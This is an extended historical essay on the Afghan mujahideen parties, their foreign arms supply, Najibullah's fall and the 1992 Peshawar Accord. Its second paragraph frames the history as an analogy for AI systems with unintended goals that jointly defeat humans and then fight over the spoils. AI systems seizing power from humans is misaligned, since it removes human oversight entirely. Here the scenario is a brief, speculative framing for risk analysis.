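# The Afghan mujahideen civil war of 1992–1996, and whether victors without a dominant faction turn on each other

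## The resistance parties and what held them together, 1978–1989

In the Afghan civil war of 1992–1996, the armed groups that had just defeated the country's communist government fought each other. These groups, known collectively as the mujahideen, never formed a single organisation. From 1978 they fought the government in Kabul, and from December 1979 to February 1989 they also fought the Soviet army that kept it in power. The last communist president, Najibullah, fell in April 1992, and within days the parties were fighting each other for the capital. Kabul had come through the earlier war with little damage, and Jeremy Bowen, who reported from the city for the BBC in 1992, told Human Rights Watch that he was surprised to find it so intact. By the time a newer movement, the Taliban, took Kabul in September 1996, the mujahideen had ruined much of it.

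The resistance parties had been allies for more than ten years, yet they fought each other over the capital they had won and destroyed it. Writers on AI risk ask whether several AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend would similarly fight over the result after defeating humans together. The Afghan parties turned on each other in good part because, in the 1980s, they had a common enemy and common suppliers but no common command.

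### A revolt without a centre

On 27 April 1978 the People's Democratic Party of Afghanistan, a small Marxist-Leninist group, seized power in a coup and killed President Muhammad Daoud Khan and most of his family. The party had two hostile wings, Khalq and Parcham. Khalq soon purged Parcham, then went after anyone who might lead an opposition. *Casting Shadows* (2005), the Afghanistan Justice Project's record of war crimes, draws largely on interviews with witnesses and lists the targets as tribal and clan leaders, clergy, teachers, former officials, Islamists and Maoists. Tens of thousands of people disappeared in twenty months.

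Uprisings against this campaign broke out in Kunar in the east, in the central highlands of Hazarajat, and in Kabul, and the army garrison at Herat mutinied in March 1979. The rebels in each place had their own grievances and leaders, and no national party directed them. On 25 December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded. Its commandos killed the Khalq president, Hafizullah Amin, and Moscow replaced him with Babrak Karmal of Parcham. The Soviet force grew to as many as 105,000 men, while desertion had cut the Afghan army to 30,000 at most.

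The invasion gave the scattered revolts a common enemy. It also moved much of Afghan politics abroad, because Soviet bombing emptied large parts of the countryside. The political scientist Barnett Rubin (1996), in *Afghanistan*, counts about 3.5 million Afghan refugees in Pakistan and 2 million in Iran at the height of the war. The men who claimed to lead the resistance set up their offices among the refugees, mostly in the Pakistani border city of Peshawar.

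The leader of a resistance party lived in exile and had money, weapons and foreign contacts, while commanders inside Afghanistan did the fighting. Each commander drew his followers from his own valley, tribe or religious network, and many joined a party mainly to get arms. The CIA's *The Insurgent Supply Network in Afghanistan* (1985) put the number of full-time and part-time fighters at 150,000 or more, up from between 50,000 and 100,000 at the time of the Soviet invasion.

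### The parties and their leaders

Three of the main parties grew out of one student group at Kabul University, the Muslim Youth, which took the name Jamiat-e Islami in 1972 after several professors joined it. A government crackdown drove many members into Pakistan in 1973 and 1974, and Human Rights Watch recounts that the exiles split there. Burhanuddin Rabbani, a professor of theology, kept control of Jamiat. Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, an engineering student, led a breakaway party, Hezb-e Islami, in 1976–77, so the quarrel between his followers and Rabbani's began before the war. In 1979 an older cleric, Yunus Khalis, left Hekmatyar and founded a second party under the same name.

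Abdul Rasul Sayyaf came out of prison in 1980 and headed a coalition of the Peshawar groups. It soon broke up, and he then built a fourth Islamist party, Ittihad-e Islami. Three more parties, which American officials called moderate, had roots in the older religious and royal establishment.

| Party | Leader | Social base | Main areas in the 1980s | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamiat-e Islami (Jamiat) | Burhanuddin Rabbani; chief commander Ahmad Shah Massoud | Mainly Tajik, with some Pashtuns | From Herat across the north to Badakhshan; the Panjshir valley | American and Saudi arms through Pakistan |
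| Hezb-e Islami | Gulbuddin Hekmatyar | Mainly Pashtun Islamists | Scattered pockets across the country | The same channel; Pakistan's favourite |
| The Khalis party | Yunus Khalis | Pashtuns of the east | Nangarhar and Paktia | The same channel |
| Ittihad-e Islami (Ittihad) | Abdul Rasul Sayyaf | Mainly Pashtun, close to Saudi Wahhabism | Little territory; commanders attracted by its funds | The same channel, plus Saudi money of its own |
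| Harakat-e Inqilab | Mohammad Nabi Mohammadi | Pashtun clergy and their students | The south, from Nimroz to Logar | The same channel |
| National Liberation Front | Sibghatullah Mojaddedi | Pashtun followers of his Sufi order; royalists | Parts of the east; militarily weak | The same channel |
| National Islamic Front | Sayed Ahmad Gailani | Pashtun tribes and followers of his Sufi order; royalists | Paktia and nearby provinces | The same channel, with a small share |
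| Shia parties; most merged into Hezb-e Wahdat (Wahdat) in 1989 | Abdul Ali Mazari, leader of Wahdat | Hazara Shia | Hazarajat | Iran |

The first seven parties in the table were Sunni, and the CIA classed six as Pashtun and only Jamiat as Tajik. Ethnicity alone therefore explains little about the rivalries of the 1980s, since Pashtun leaders competed with each other as well as with Rabbani. They also disagreed about the exiled king, Zahir Shah. Gailani and Mojaddedi wanted him to have a role in the country's future, while Hekmatyar and Khalis rejected him outright. Time's *Afghanistan Rebels with Too Many Causes* placed Gailani at the pro-Western and secular end, and Sayyaf among the fundamentalists.

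The Shia parties were outside the Peshawar system and had no share in the offices and supplies that its Sunni leaders argued over. A traditional council under Sayyid Ali Beheshti controlled Hazarajat early in the war, until rival Hazara groups loyal to Iran's revolution drove it from most of the region. Eight Shia groups formed an alliance under Iranian sponsorship in 1987, and most of them merged into Wahdat two years later.

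### How the arms reached the fighters

Most foreign support for the Sunni parties travelled along one route, which Pakistan controlled. The United States and Saudi Arabia agreed to split the cost equally, according to Prince Turki al-Faisal, the former head of Saudi intelligence, in Dawn's *US made deal to buy back weapons from mujahideen*. The CIA then bought Soviet-designed weapons, mainly from Egypt and China. *Afghan Rebel Aid Enriches Generals*, a newspaper column for which the reporter Dale Van Atta travelled to Pakistan, reported that most shipments landed at Karachi under labels such as food or engineering parts, that customs agents deliberately ignored them, and that trucks and trains carried the crates to warehouses in Peshawar and Quetta.

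From the port onwards, Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), Pakistan's military intelligence agency, controlled the cargo and divided it among the seven parties that Pakistan recognised. Each party then chose which commanders to supply. According to the CIA, the choice depended on the strategic value of a commander's area, the size of his group, how much it fought, its losses, and his influence and personal contacts in Pakistan. Supplied commanders had to arrange their own transport from the border, by mule, horse or small truck in the east and by larger truck or camel in the west. Costs rose with distance, so groups far from Pakistan were more poorly armed than those in the border provinces.

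Secrecy was one reason for the arrangement, because Pakistan feared a Soviet attack. Its ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, told his intelligence chief that "the water in Afghanistan must boil at the right temperature", according to Business Recorder's *The Afghanistan File*, an account from the Saudi side of the alliance. The same account reports that ISI at first handed arms to individual commanders, and that the fragmentation of the resistance made the aid less effective than its donors wanted.

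Channeling supplies through parties reduced that fragmentation somewhat. As many as 84 resistance groups had sprung up in Peshawar by 1980, and a commander who wanted regular supplies now had good reason to join one of seven. But the same rule also kept all seven going, most clearly Gailani's. The CIA judged his fighters neither very active nor effective, and he complained loudly that the fundamentalists got more, but he still received arms. Without arms to offer, his party might have lost its commanders to a stronger one and disappeared. Sayyaf had even less of a following at the start, but Human Rights Watch observed that Saudi aid enabled him to attract commanders inside Afghanistan. A commander who fell out with one leader could turn to another party in Peshawar.

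It is harder to show that Pakistan wanted the resistance divided. It did not let parties it considered less Islamic organise openly, and it opposed the return of the king, around whom many refugees might have rallied. Both policies removed possible centres of a national movement. But if Pakistan had simply wanted weak clients, it would have had little reason to favour Hekmatyar so heavily over the others.

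### Hekmatyar's share

Hekmatyar undisputedly benefited greatly from the aid pipeline, but how much he received is uncertain. Human Rights Watch estimates that the mujahideen received $6 billion to $12 billion in military aid during the 1980s, mainly from the United States and Saudi Arabia, with less from Iran and China. The Soviet Union gave the Kabul government an estimated $36 billion to $48 billion in military aid. The American magazine Mother Jones, in *Your Tax Dollars at War* (2009), puts the American contribution to the mujahideen at $3 billion, including $600 million that the CIA gave Hekmatyar. An equal Saudi contribution would bring the total to $6 billion, the bottom of the Human Rights Watch range.

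The estimates of his share differ more. By the magazine's figures, he got a fifth of the American money, somewhat more than the seventh that an even split would have given him. Human Rights Watch writes that he received the majority of all assistance from the United States, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Both can be right only if he received at least $2.4 billion from Saudi and Pakistani sources. That is possible, but the two estimates are too loose to establish it. The claim that he received more than any other leader is better supported.

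Muhammad Yusuf, the Pakistani officer who ran distribution from 1984, gave ISI's official explanation that each party's allotment depended on efficiency and use in combat and was adjusted frequently. *The Controversy Over Weapons Distribution*, from the Library of Congress, points out how such rules helped Hekmatyar. ISI counted participation in its training courses, and a party with tight control over its men in Pakistan could easily fill the places. Hekmatyar also had close connections with Pakistani army staff, and geography favoured the Pashtun south and east. Neutral criteria could therefore produce lopsided allotments, and the other parties saw only the allotments. They believed they had fought the Soviets at least as hard as Hezb-e Islami with less help, and they resented Hekmatyar's demands for an outsized share of power after the war.

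Theft added to the ill feeling. Some resistance sources claimed that as much as 60 per cent of supplies went missing. The CIA, which had reason to defend its own programme, thought 10 to 30 per cent more likely. In the press report *Arms for Rebels Siphoned Off*, Ezim Wardak, a resistance official in Peshawar, blamed Afghans as well as Pakistani officers. He said of the Afghans, "They call themselves mujaheddin but they are really businessmen."

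### Fighting among allies

The parties killed each other's members throughout the 1980s. Some of this violence was close to banditry. One commander from a small group without a supplier in Peshawar stopped caravans entering Kandahar province and took their weapons. The CIA noted in one assessment that caravans scattered by Soviet attacks regrouped quickly because they needed the numbers to protect themselves against rival mujahideen. In the same assessment, it reported that groups warned each other of Soviet operations. Whether groups cooperated or robbed each other depended on the valley and the commander.

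Other attacks were deliberate policy. Hezb-e Islami had a reputation for raiding Massoud's forces and blocking their food and arms. The journalist Steve Coll, cited in the encyclopedia article *Afghan Civil War (1989–1992)*, wrote that Hekmatyar did this so often that officials in Washington wondered whether he was a Soviet agent. Graham Fuller, a former CIA chief in Kabul, told Mother Jones that Hekmatyar "spent a lot more of his time fighting other mujahideen than killing Soviets". Fuller's comment is hostile and includes no numbers, but it fits the reports of the time.

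In Pakistan the contest took the form of abduction and murder. Hezb-e Islami, Ittihad and the Khalis party ran prisons near Peshawar and along the border, and shared some of them. Human Rights Watch reported that one, at a Hezb-e Islami camp north of Peshawar, may have held 1,200 people. The inmates of such prisons included refugees who had criticised the parties' leaders.

The best-known victim of the killings was Sayd Bahauddin Majrooh, a poet who edited a respected bulletin on the war. He published a survey in which 70 per cent of Afghan refugees preferred the former king to any mujahideen leader. Some months later, on 11 February 1988, a gunman shot him dead at his home. Witnesses told the Afghanistan Justice Project that Hekmatyar had assigned the killing to an officer in his party's intelligence wing, and that the Peshawar police had orders not to stop the officer's car. Pakistan never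 credibly investigated the murder.

Such killings left personal feuds. Mojaddedi hated Hekmatyar partly because Hezb-e Islami men had killed his son, according to *Dossiers of Alliance-7 Rebel Leaders* (Lyakhovskiy, 1999). The dossiers come from the Soviet side and are full of accusations against all seven leaders, so this claim should be treated with caution. Testimony from lower down the ranks is less open to that objection. A former army officer who spent more than five years in the government's prisons in the 1980s told the Afghanistan Justice Project that Sunni prisoners in one room answered the same call to prayer in four separate congregations, one each for Hezb-e Islami, Jamiat, a Salafi group and the remaining prisoners.

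The patrons repeatedly tried to unite the parties. In 1985, under pressure from the Saudi king, the seven Sunni leaders formed an alliance that let them present themselves as one body at the United Nations and to Muslim states, but each party kept its own budget, prisons and chain of command. As the Soviet army withdrew, the seven leaders set up an interim government in Pakistan that left out the Iranian-backed Shia parties. In April 1990, the Los Angeles Times' *Afghan Rebels Divided, May Drop Holy War* (1990) reported that, according to Afghan, Pakistani and Western experts, the rebels had in recent weeks killed more of their own than of Najibullah's troops.

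### Massoud's government in waiting

Ahmad Shah Massoud built his own organisation, Shura-e Nazar, in the north-east. It belonged to Jamiat but had its own army and administration, with specialised departments, clear chains of command and good communications. The Afghanistan Justice Project describes this administration as far more developed than any other mujahideen faction's, and as deliberate preparation for ruling from Kabul.

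Massoud had brought most of the north-east under one authority by displacing the local commanders who stood in his way, which is roughly what none of the parties could do to the others nationally. The evidence for this comes from a prison that Shura-e Nazar ran at Lejdey, in Takhar province, from about 1983 until 1992. The provincial security department arrested suspects, questioned them in the town of Taloqan and sent them to Lejdey with a written file, where a ten-man prosecutor's department interrogated them. Former inmates described systematic beatings, electric shocks and confinement in a cage. The jail held rival commanders and political opponents of Massoud's allies, as well as prisoners of war and common criminals.

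Most commanders elsewhere were more loosely tied to their parties. Small groups especially changed sides for weapons, goods or cash, and at least one commander took his men over to the Kabul government. Hezb-e Islami was the partial exception, because Hekmatyar kept his cadres under strict discipline. But his party was strongest in its offices and camps in Pakistan and in scattered pockets of Afghan territory, while Massoud had a continuous region with a population he could tax and conscript.

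### Why no party was dominant

A dominant faction here means a member of a winning coalition that is strong enough to defeat the other members combined or deter them from fighting. By 1989 two resistance parties might have aspired to dominance, but no party had achieved it. Jamiat had the largest following and the most territory, but much of that territory was far from the Pakistani border and its supplies. Hezb-e Islami had the largest share of the arms and the strongest support from ISI, but it had enemies in almost every other party. Massoud kept expanding despite Hekmatyar's raids, and his growing strength did not deter Hekmatyar from continuing them.

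Foreign aid made it harder to judge the parties' relative strength. A party's strength depended partly on decisions in Islamabad, Riyadh, Washington and Tehran, and a patron could restore a client that had lost ground. The parties had also never fought each other at full strength, because most of their effort still went into fighting the Soviet army and the government's own forces, including Abdul Rashid Dostum's northern militia. Hekmatyar and Massoud could each reasonably expect to end up stronger than the other. Meanwhile, Afghanistan probably received more light weapons in the 1980s than any other country. Human Rights Watch reports an estimate that by 1992 it held more of them than India and Pakistan combined.

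## The fall of Najibullah's government, 1989–April 1992

The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan on 15 February 1989. American intelligence expected the government they had been protecting to last three to six months, and Pakistan's ISI also expected it to fall soon. Its president, Najibullah, had headed the secret police before he replaced Babrak Karmal as party leader in 1986. He stayed in power for more than three years after the withdrawal, and his army was still well armed when he fell. How that army broke up largely determined which weapons and soldiers each faction had when the fight for Kabul began.

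### The exile government and the attack on Jalalabad

Rubin (1993) recounts in *Post-Cold War State Disintegration* that Washington and Islamabad were so sure of a military victory that they pursued one instead of a settlement with Kabul. At their insistence, the seven Sunni parties chose an interim government in Pakistan in February 1989. Almost all its members were exiled Pashtun leaders from the east. It excluded the Shia parties, the commanders fighting inside Afghanistan, and the former royal officials who had fled to the West. It was also based outside Afghanistan, which made it harder to win recognition from the United States and other countries.

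ISI planned to give it one by capturing Jalalabad, the main city of the east. The attack began on 5 March 1989 with about 10,000 men, mostly from Hezb-e Islami and Ittihad, along with Arab volunteers. They took the airfield but then met the army's main defences of bunkers, barbed wire and minefields. Strmecki's eyewitness report, *Fighting for Jalalabad*, described fortified mountaintop posts whose artillery controlled the whole plain. Government aircraft flew about 20 missions a day, and crews near Kabul fired more than 400 Scud missiles in support of the garrison. By mid-May the attackers had got no further and were running out of ammunition. In July the army recaptured its base at Samarkhel, outside the city.

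The attackers were guerrillas with little experience of assaulting a defended city, but Rubin also blames poor coordination among the parties. The government could still bring supplies south through the Salang Pass, on the road that linked Kabul to the Soviet border. By some accounts Massoud was supposed to close the pass and failed, though he never claimed any part in the operation. He complained afterwards that without a unified command the mujahideen could not attack on several fronts at once, so the government could concentrate its forces on a single front.

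In the summer of 1989, Massoud was trying to capture Kunduz, an important northern city, when fighters from Hekmatyar's Hezb-e Islami massacred ten of his senior commanders, and he called off the attack. By then, Hezb-e Islami had also stopped supporting the interim government, which had been formed only months earlier. Some local commanders who had fought at Jalalabad made truces with Kabul.

### Soviet supplies and a divided resistance

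The Soviet army handed over large stocks of weapons as it left, and deliveries continued afterward. Weitz, in *Moscow's Endgame in Afghanistan*, cites observers' estimates from 1990 that put Soviet economic and military aid at between $2 billion and $6 billion a year. The United States gave the resistance about $300 million in military aid, and Saudi Arabia gave roughly the same. The comparison is loose because the Soviet figure includes civilian goods, but Najibullah needed those too. The Pakistani journalist Ahmed Rashid, whom Weitz quotes, thought Soviet food and fuel were as important as weapons in keeping the cities going and winning over mujahideen.

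With these supplies the army could hold the cities, although it gave up much of the countryside. That was enough for Najibullah. An Afghan official remarked that Najibullah "wins by not losing, and the mujaheddin lose by not winning."

Weitz describes a collective action problem within the resistance, in which every member wants a result but would rather leave the work of achieving it to the others. All the parties wanted Najibullah gone, but a party that stormed a city would lose men and ammunition, leaving it weaker against its rivals even if it succeeded. Each therefore had reason to hold back its best forces and let another party make the assault. Reports at the time suggested that Hekmatyar's commanders were saving men and weapons for the contest after the war.

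The parties could still cooperate on a local objective. In March 1991, fighters from several parties under the commander Jalaluddin Haqqani captured Khost, a garrison town near the Pakistani border, after government aircraft could no longer keep it supplied. This was their only large success of these years. Meanwhile, Najibullah made local truces with many commanders, gave most cabinet posts to people outside his party, and renamed the party Watan (Homeland). He also tried to persuade Massoud to become his defence minister.

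### The Tanai coup attempt

The government had its own divisions. Khalq, the first wing of the communist party to rule, recruited mainly among rural Pashtuns, while its rival Parcham drew on the Persian-speaking urban elite. Najibullah's appointment split Parcham, because he came from its Pashtun minority and most of Karmal's supporters were not Pashtun.

Shahnawaz Tanai, the defence minister and a member of Khalq, disliked Najibullah's offers to the mujahideen and believed that Khalq was losing its share of power. Yet he negotiated secretly with Hekmatyar, and on 6 March 1990 he launched a coup. It almost killed Najibullah, and the fighting damaged 46 military aircraft. When the coup failed, Tanai fled to Pakistan and joined Hekmatyar.

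Tanai, a hardline communist, and Hekmatyar, the most uncompromising of the Islamists, became allies despite their opposed ideologies. Rubin observes that feuds within the communist and Islamist movements, both with strong ethnic overtones, ultimately overrode the differences between them. Both men were Pashtuns with rivals in their own camps. A successful coup would also have brought Hekmatyar into Kabul without the help of the other resistance parties, and he planned something similar in April 1992. Najibullah purged the army of Tanai's supporters and came out of the crisis looking stronger, but from then on he trusted regular government institutions less and governed more through personal allies.

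### Dostum's militia becomes an army division

Najibullah also relied on militias. The Ministry of State Security signed agreements with armed groups, many of them former mujahideen, and gave them cash, weapons and control of their own areas in return for a ceasefire. This brought peace to many districts, but it also drew recruits away from the army, because they preferred to serve near home. By 1991 the militias may have had as many as 170,000 men. They robbed travellers, extorted money from traders and fought one another, and in September 1990 Najibullah ordered them all out of Kabul.

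Abdul Rashid Dostum commanded the most important of these forces. He had trained as a paratrooper during his national service and was working in the oil fields near Shiberghan, in the northern province of Jawzjan, when the communists took power in 1978. The new government armed the workers there to protect the installations, and encouraged Dostum to enlist because of his military training. According to the Afghanistan Justice Project, his unit grew from a platoon into a company by 1987 and a regiment by 1988. The project says it became the army's 53rd Division in 1989, while Giustozzi (2005), in *The ethnicisation of an Afghan faction*, gives 1988. Delegations from Jawzjan had lobbied Najibullah in person for the promotion. The division reported directly to him, bypassing the defence ministry.

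Dostum's subordinates rose with him and were loyal to him personally. Several Uzbek mujahideen commanders also brought their men over to him in the late 1980s. Some came for money, others because they thought the Pashtun-dominated parties in Peshawar were hostile to minorities. Most militias stayed in their own districts, but Dostum's men fought in Kandahar, Logar and Khost and around Kabul. By the end they numbered about 40,000 and were the only force that could still mount large offensives for the government.

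A second northern militia guarded the road that carried Najibullah's Soviet supplies. It belonged to the Ismailis, a small Shia community living along the road between the Salang Pass and the north. Najibullah made their leader, Sayyid Mansur Nadiri, a general and governor of Baghlan province. Nadiri's force, which *Militarization of Ethnicity* puts at 13,000 men in 1989, also became an army division. So by 1990 Najibullah depended on northern minorities for both his best attacking troops and the safety of his supply road.

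In Moscow in July 1990, Dostum reportedly declared that the Uzbeks and Turkmens of the north would no longer tolerate Pashtuns commanding everything. In January 1992, Najibullah tried to bring the region back under central control by replacing Abdul Momin, a Tajik general there who had been passing information to Massoud, with a Pashtun from Khalq. Dostum refused to accept the new general. Giustozzi sees the revolt that followed as a defence of the autonomy that northern commanders had won by fighting the insurgency. The commanders joined local mujahideen in an alliance called the Movement of the North, the forerunner of Junbish.

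Money probably mattered as much as ethnicity. The commanders had served a Pashtun president for years while he could supply them. He tried to tighten his control over them in the same month that Soviet aid stopped.

### The end of superpower aid

The superpowers had argued since 1988 about ending military aid to both sides. Before the Geneva Accords, which provided for the Soviet withdrawal, Washington proposed a mutual cut-off and Moscow refused. After the withdrawal, Gorbachev asked for a cut-off once his government had delivered large stocks to Kabul, but the Americans refused because they expected the mujahideen to win. By late 1990 the Americans no longer expected a mujahideen victory and accepted the idea in principle, but Moscow now wanted Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to stop their aid as well.

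The failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 left the Soviet government too weak to hold out for such terms. In September it agreed with the United States that both would stop supplying arms from 1 January 1992. This hurt Najibullah far more than the mujahideen because he lost his only large supplier. The Soviet Union itself ceased to exist in December. Hekmatyar, by contrast, had stockpiled weapons and had received captured Iraqi tanks through the CIA during 1991. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1993* (1993) adds that he reportedly continued to receive help in 1992 from former ISI officers and others in Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and elsewhere in the Middle East.

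In January 1992 the Afghan air force stopped flying for lack of fuel. The army was short of food, and its desertion rate had risen by 60 per cent between 1990 and 1991. Yet Country Studies' *The Fall of Kabul, April 1992* says that the army's units had enough supplies to fight indefinitely and were still better equipped than the mujahideen. Both accounts can be true if the army had ammunition but the state could no longer feed a city, pay militias or keep aircraft flying. The mujahideen parties were as divided in early 1992 as in 1989, so their quarrels alone cannot explain why Najibullah had lasted so long. He had also needed Soviet aid, and he fell less than four months after it stopped.

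### From the resignation to the race for Kabul

On 18 March 1992 Najibullah announced that he would hand over all powers to an interim government as soon as the United Nations had arranged one. Human Rights Watch reports that the United States and Pakistan had pressed him hard, through the UN, to step down. The next day Dostum openly broke with the government. His troops and forces from Jamiat and Wahdat took control of Mazar-e Sharif, the largest city in the north. The garrison negotiated a surrender, but the occupiers reportedly shot some government soldiers.

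The Christian Science Monitor's *Consequences in Kabul*, written in April 1992, treats Najibullah's 18 March promise to resign as the trigger for the collapse. Officers and officials did not know whether they would have a place in the new order, and some quickly negotiated their own terms with the resistance. Massoud in particular welcomed them. The promise explains the speed of the collapse in Kabul better than the loss of Mazar-e Sharif does, since the northern revolt had begun in January. Officers who thought Najibullah might survive had some reason to stay with him, but once he promised to resign, they needed to find another protector before their colleagues did.

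UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali presented a transition plan on 10 April. A council of impartial Afghans, mostly elders and tribal leaders living abroad, would fly to Kabul on the night of 15 April and accept power from Najibullah, who would then leave on a UN aircraft. The council would call an assembly in Kabul to choose an interim government, and the mujahideen would stay outside the city in the meantime. All the parties approved the plan, but only grudgingly, according to Ruttig's article *Schnelle Lösung in Afghanistan nicht in Sicht*, written shortly after the fall.

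The UN had no force to keep the factions out of Kabul. Rubin notes that the Security Council had sent troops or administrators to oversee transitions in some other countries, but for Afghanistan the General Assembly had only asked the Secretary-General to use his good offices. While the diplomats worked on the council, Massoud's and Dostum's men seized the Bagram airbase and much of the plain north of Kabul. Hekmatyar moved his forces up to the city from the south.

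On 15 April some of the parties withdrew their consent. The chief UN mediator, Benon Sevan, flew into Kabul without the council that night to collect Najibullah. Militiamen blocked the president's car on the way to the airport, which rebels already controlled, and he took refuge in the UN compound, where he stayed for four years. According to *World Report 1993*, the people who stopped him were members of his own party allied with the rebels. The Los Angeles Times article *Afghan Leader Forced Out by Army, Rebels* reported that state radio announced he had "illegally resigned" and "stealthily" fled. It described a slow coup that dissidents in the army and the party had planned with Massoud over several months.

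The generals who now held Kabul offered to make Massoud head of state, but he declined. He stayed north of the city, where he met Dostum around 18 April, and waited while party leaders in Peshawar negotiated over a government. The Los Angeles Times' *Afghans Try to Forge Alliances to Avert Chaos* reported the generals' warnings that fundamentalist factions were closing in to stop an alliance between the regime and more moderate rebels. But foreign military analysts in the city saw no sign of an imminent attack and had counted only five incoming rockets in 24 hours.

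Hekmatyar was preparing to enter Kabul without a siege. Pashtun officials in the interior and defence ministries let his men into the city in small numbers, and by 24 April he was about to take control of it. That day Massoud's and Dostum's forces moved in from the north and occupied most of the ministries. Jamiat fighters then attacked the men from Hekmatyar's Hezb-e Islami who held the interior ministry and the presidential palace, and drove them south. Street fighting and shelling continued through 26 April, when the leaders in Peshawar announced a power-sharing agreement, the Peshawar Accord. By 27 April Hekmatyar's main force was outside Kabul but still had the city within artillery range.

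### The division of the army

In these weeks the government's forces divided roughly along ethnic lines, which in Kabul mostly followed the old split between Khalq and Parcham.

| Part of the old government | Main destination | What that faction gained |
|---|---|---|
| Pashtun officers and police, mostly Khalq | Hezb-e Islami; some later joined Ittihad | Entry into Kabul and trained officers; Hezb-e Islami also seized some Scud missiles |
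| Tajik officers, mostly Parcham | Massoud | The Kabul garrison and its depots, artillery and tanks around the city, part of the air force |
| Uzbek and Turkmen officers; most of the northern command | Junbish | The 53rd Division, the stores at Hairatan on the northern border, part of the air force |

A battalion commander in Shura-e Nazar told the Afghanistan Justice Project that one of Massoud's aides first reached an agreement with Nabi Azimi, the deputy defence minister, and other generals. He said Massoud's forces then entered the city and ran the fighting from the Kabul garrison, where Azimi and his colleagues sat with Massoud's men and supplied weapons from the army's depots. Massoud's forces did not need to bring heavy guns at first, he said, because they took over the tanks and artillery already dug in around the capital.

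The ethnic sorting was far from complete. Many soldiers deserted, and others joined whichever mujahideen group came from their home province. When Junbish held its founding congress in June 1992, its executive council had 14 Uzbeks, 8 Tajiks, 6 Hazaras and members of several smaller groups. It had no Pashtuns, although many lived in the north. Giustozzi attributes their absence to the movement's origin in a revolt against Pashtun control of the northern army, and notes that it still recruited Pashtun commanders. Shared language and background also made it easier for officers to find contacts across the front line, and an officer who needed a protector within days was likely to turn to people he could already reach.

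As a result, none of the main contenders inherited the whole army. *Junbish-i Milli-yi Islami*, an Uppsala Conflict Data Program entry, gives Dostum's movement more than 40,000 troops in 1992. Massoud had gained the best positions in Kabul, but his hold on the city depended partly on Dostum, whose men had fought the mujahideen until that winter. Hekmatyar had lost the race for Kabul but still had his army. In the provinces, coalitions of mujahideen and former government commanders took over the main garrisons and paid little attention to Kabul.

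### A coalition victory or a collapse?

Country Studies attributes the fall of Kabul to factions that broke the government apart from within while it was still the stronger side. Events mostly support this. The mujahideen had failed to capture Jalalabad, and no battle decided Kabul's fate. Human Rights Watch found that government forces in Kabul put up no resistance after Najibullah's fall, and that the violence came mainly from rivalry among the factions entering the city. The timing also depended on Moscow. Weitz thought the Soviet strategy had almost succeeded before the Soviet state collapsed, and Katz likewise argues in *Lessons of the Soviet Withdrawal from Afghanistan* that the government need not have fallen.

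Massoud's men were able to take over the ministries when the government collapsed because he had cultivated officers in Kabul for months and allied with Dostum and Wahdat in the north. Together they took Mazar-e Sharif, Bagram and then the capital. Their coalition was very different from the seven-party alliance that Pakistan had sponsored. It was only a few months old, drew much of its strength from the defeated government, and did not include Hekmatyar. The first battle for Kabul therefore set this coalition against Hekmatyar, who had spent a decade in the same resistance but had played no part in the northern campaign.

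Hekmatyar's and Massoud's men had been killing each other since the 1980s, so their first battle for Kabul continued an old war with much better weapons. Only the later breakdown between Massoud, Dostum and Wahdat is a clear case of partners in a successful campaign turning on each other. Anyone who uses 1992 as a precedent for war among victors should treat the two separately.

The collapse also made that battle more likely and more destructive. Najibullah's army left its arsenal almost intact, and the factions had about ten days between his fall and their entry into Kabul to settle who would get it. A faction that waited for the negotiators in Peshawar risked losing the ministries and depots to a rival. If the factions had needed to defeat the army in the field, the fighting would have used up or destroyed much of the arsenal and given them a better idea of one another's strength before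 they reached the capital.

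## The Peshawar Accord and the first battles for Kabul, April–December 1992

The Peshawar Accord of 26 April 1992 created the Islamic State of Afghanistan, whose first president took office two days later. According to *The Peshawar Accord, April 25, 1992*, from the Library of Congress, the party leaders reached the agreement in haste, under Pakistani guidance and some pressure. Massoud had in effect handed them the capital before they had any understanding of how to govern it.

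### The twelve clauses

The *Peshawar Accord* (1992) is dated 24 April, the day Massoud's and Dostum's forces moved into Kabul. Clause 1 provided for a 51-member body to enter Afghanistan and take over power from Kabul's rulers without conditions. Sibghatullah Mojaddedi, leader of the small National Liberation Front, would head this body and be president for two months. The body would then stay on for four more months as an interim Islamic Council, still chaired by Mojaddedi. Under clause 2, Rabbani would be president during those four months and head a separate Leadership Council. Clause 3 ruled out any extension, "even by a day".

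Most of the other clauses shared out offices among the parties.

| Office | Recipient |
|---|---|
| President, first two months | Mojaddedi (National Liberation Front) |
| President, next four months | Rabbani (Jamiat) |
| Prime minister | Hezb-e Islami |
| Deputy prime minister; interior ministry | Ittihad |
| Deputy prime minister; education ministry | The Khalis party |
| Deputy prime minister; foreign ministry | National Islamic Front |
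| Defence ministry | Jamiat |
| Supreme Court | Harakat-e Inqilab |
| Ministries for the Leadership Council to choose later | Wahdat and several smaller groups |

The leaders in Peshawar divided the state among all seven of the Sunni parties that Pakistan had supplied in the 1980s, in much the same proportions as in their government in exile. Only one of the seven, Jamiat, belonged to the northern coalition that held Kabul. Junbish received nothing and is not named in the accord, although Dostum's troops were helping Massoud to take the city.

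Clause 12, the vaguest, covers the period after the first six months. It provides for a two-year transitional government, on which the Islamic Council was to decide unanimously. Human Rights Watch's *Blood-Stained Hands* gives a fuller timetable, in which an assembly, or *shura*, would choose an interim government for eighteen months and elections would follow. The Library of Congress adds a provisional constitution for the assembly to ratify. The twelve clauses mention neither elections nor a constitution, so the leaders may have settled these points separately. The two versions may describe the same timetable, since the first six months and the next eighteen add up to two years. But anyone who wanted a longer term could read clause 12 as granting two full years from the end of Rabbani's four months.

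### Was Hekmatyar offered a place?

Human Rights Watch writes that the accord left Hekmatyar "entirely sidelined", but the Library of Congress writes that he had the option of becoming prime minister. Clause 5 of the accord gives that post to "Hizb-e-Islami", which must mean Hekmatyar's party because clause 7 names the Khalis party separately. The Afghanistan Justice Project also writes that the accord gave Hekmatyar's party the post, and interprets this as an attempt to restrain his opposition to the new government.

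Clause 4 partly explains the disagreement. The prime minister and cabinet had to come from the second rank of their parties, chosen by the party heads. On a strict reading, Hekmatyar could pick the prime minister but not take the job himself. Massoud, who ranked below Rabbani in Jamiat, was eligible and became defence minister. The leaders therefore gave Hezb-e Islami a place in the government, but they also gave Hekmatyar's chief rival a cabinet post, which Hekmatyar himself could not hold.

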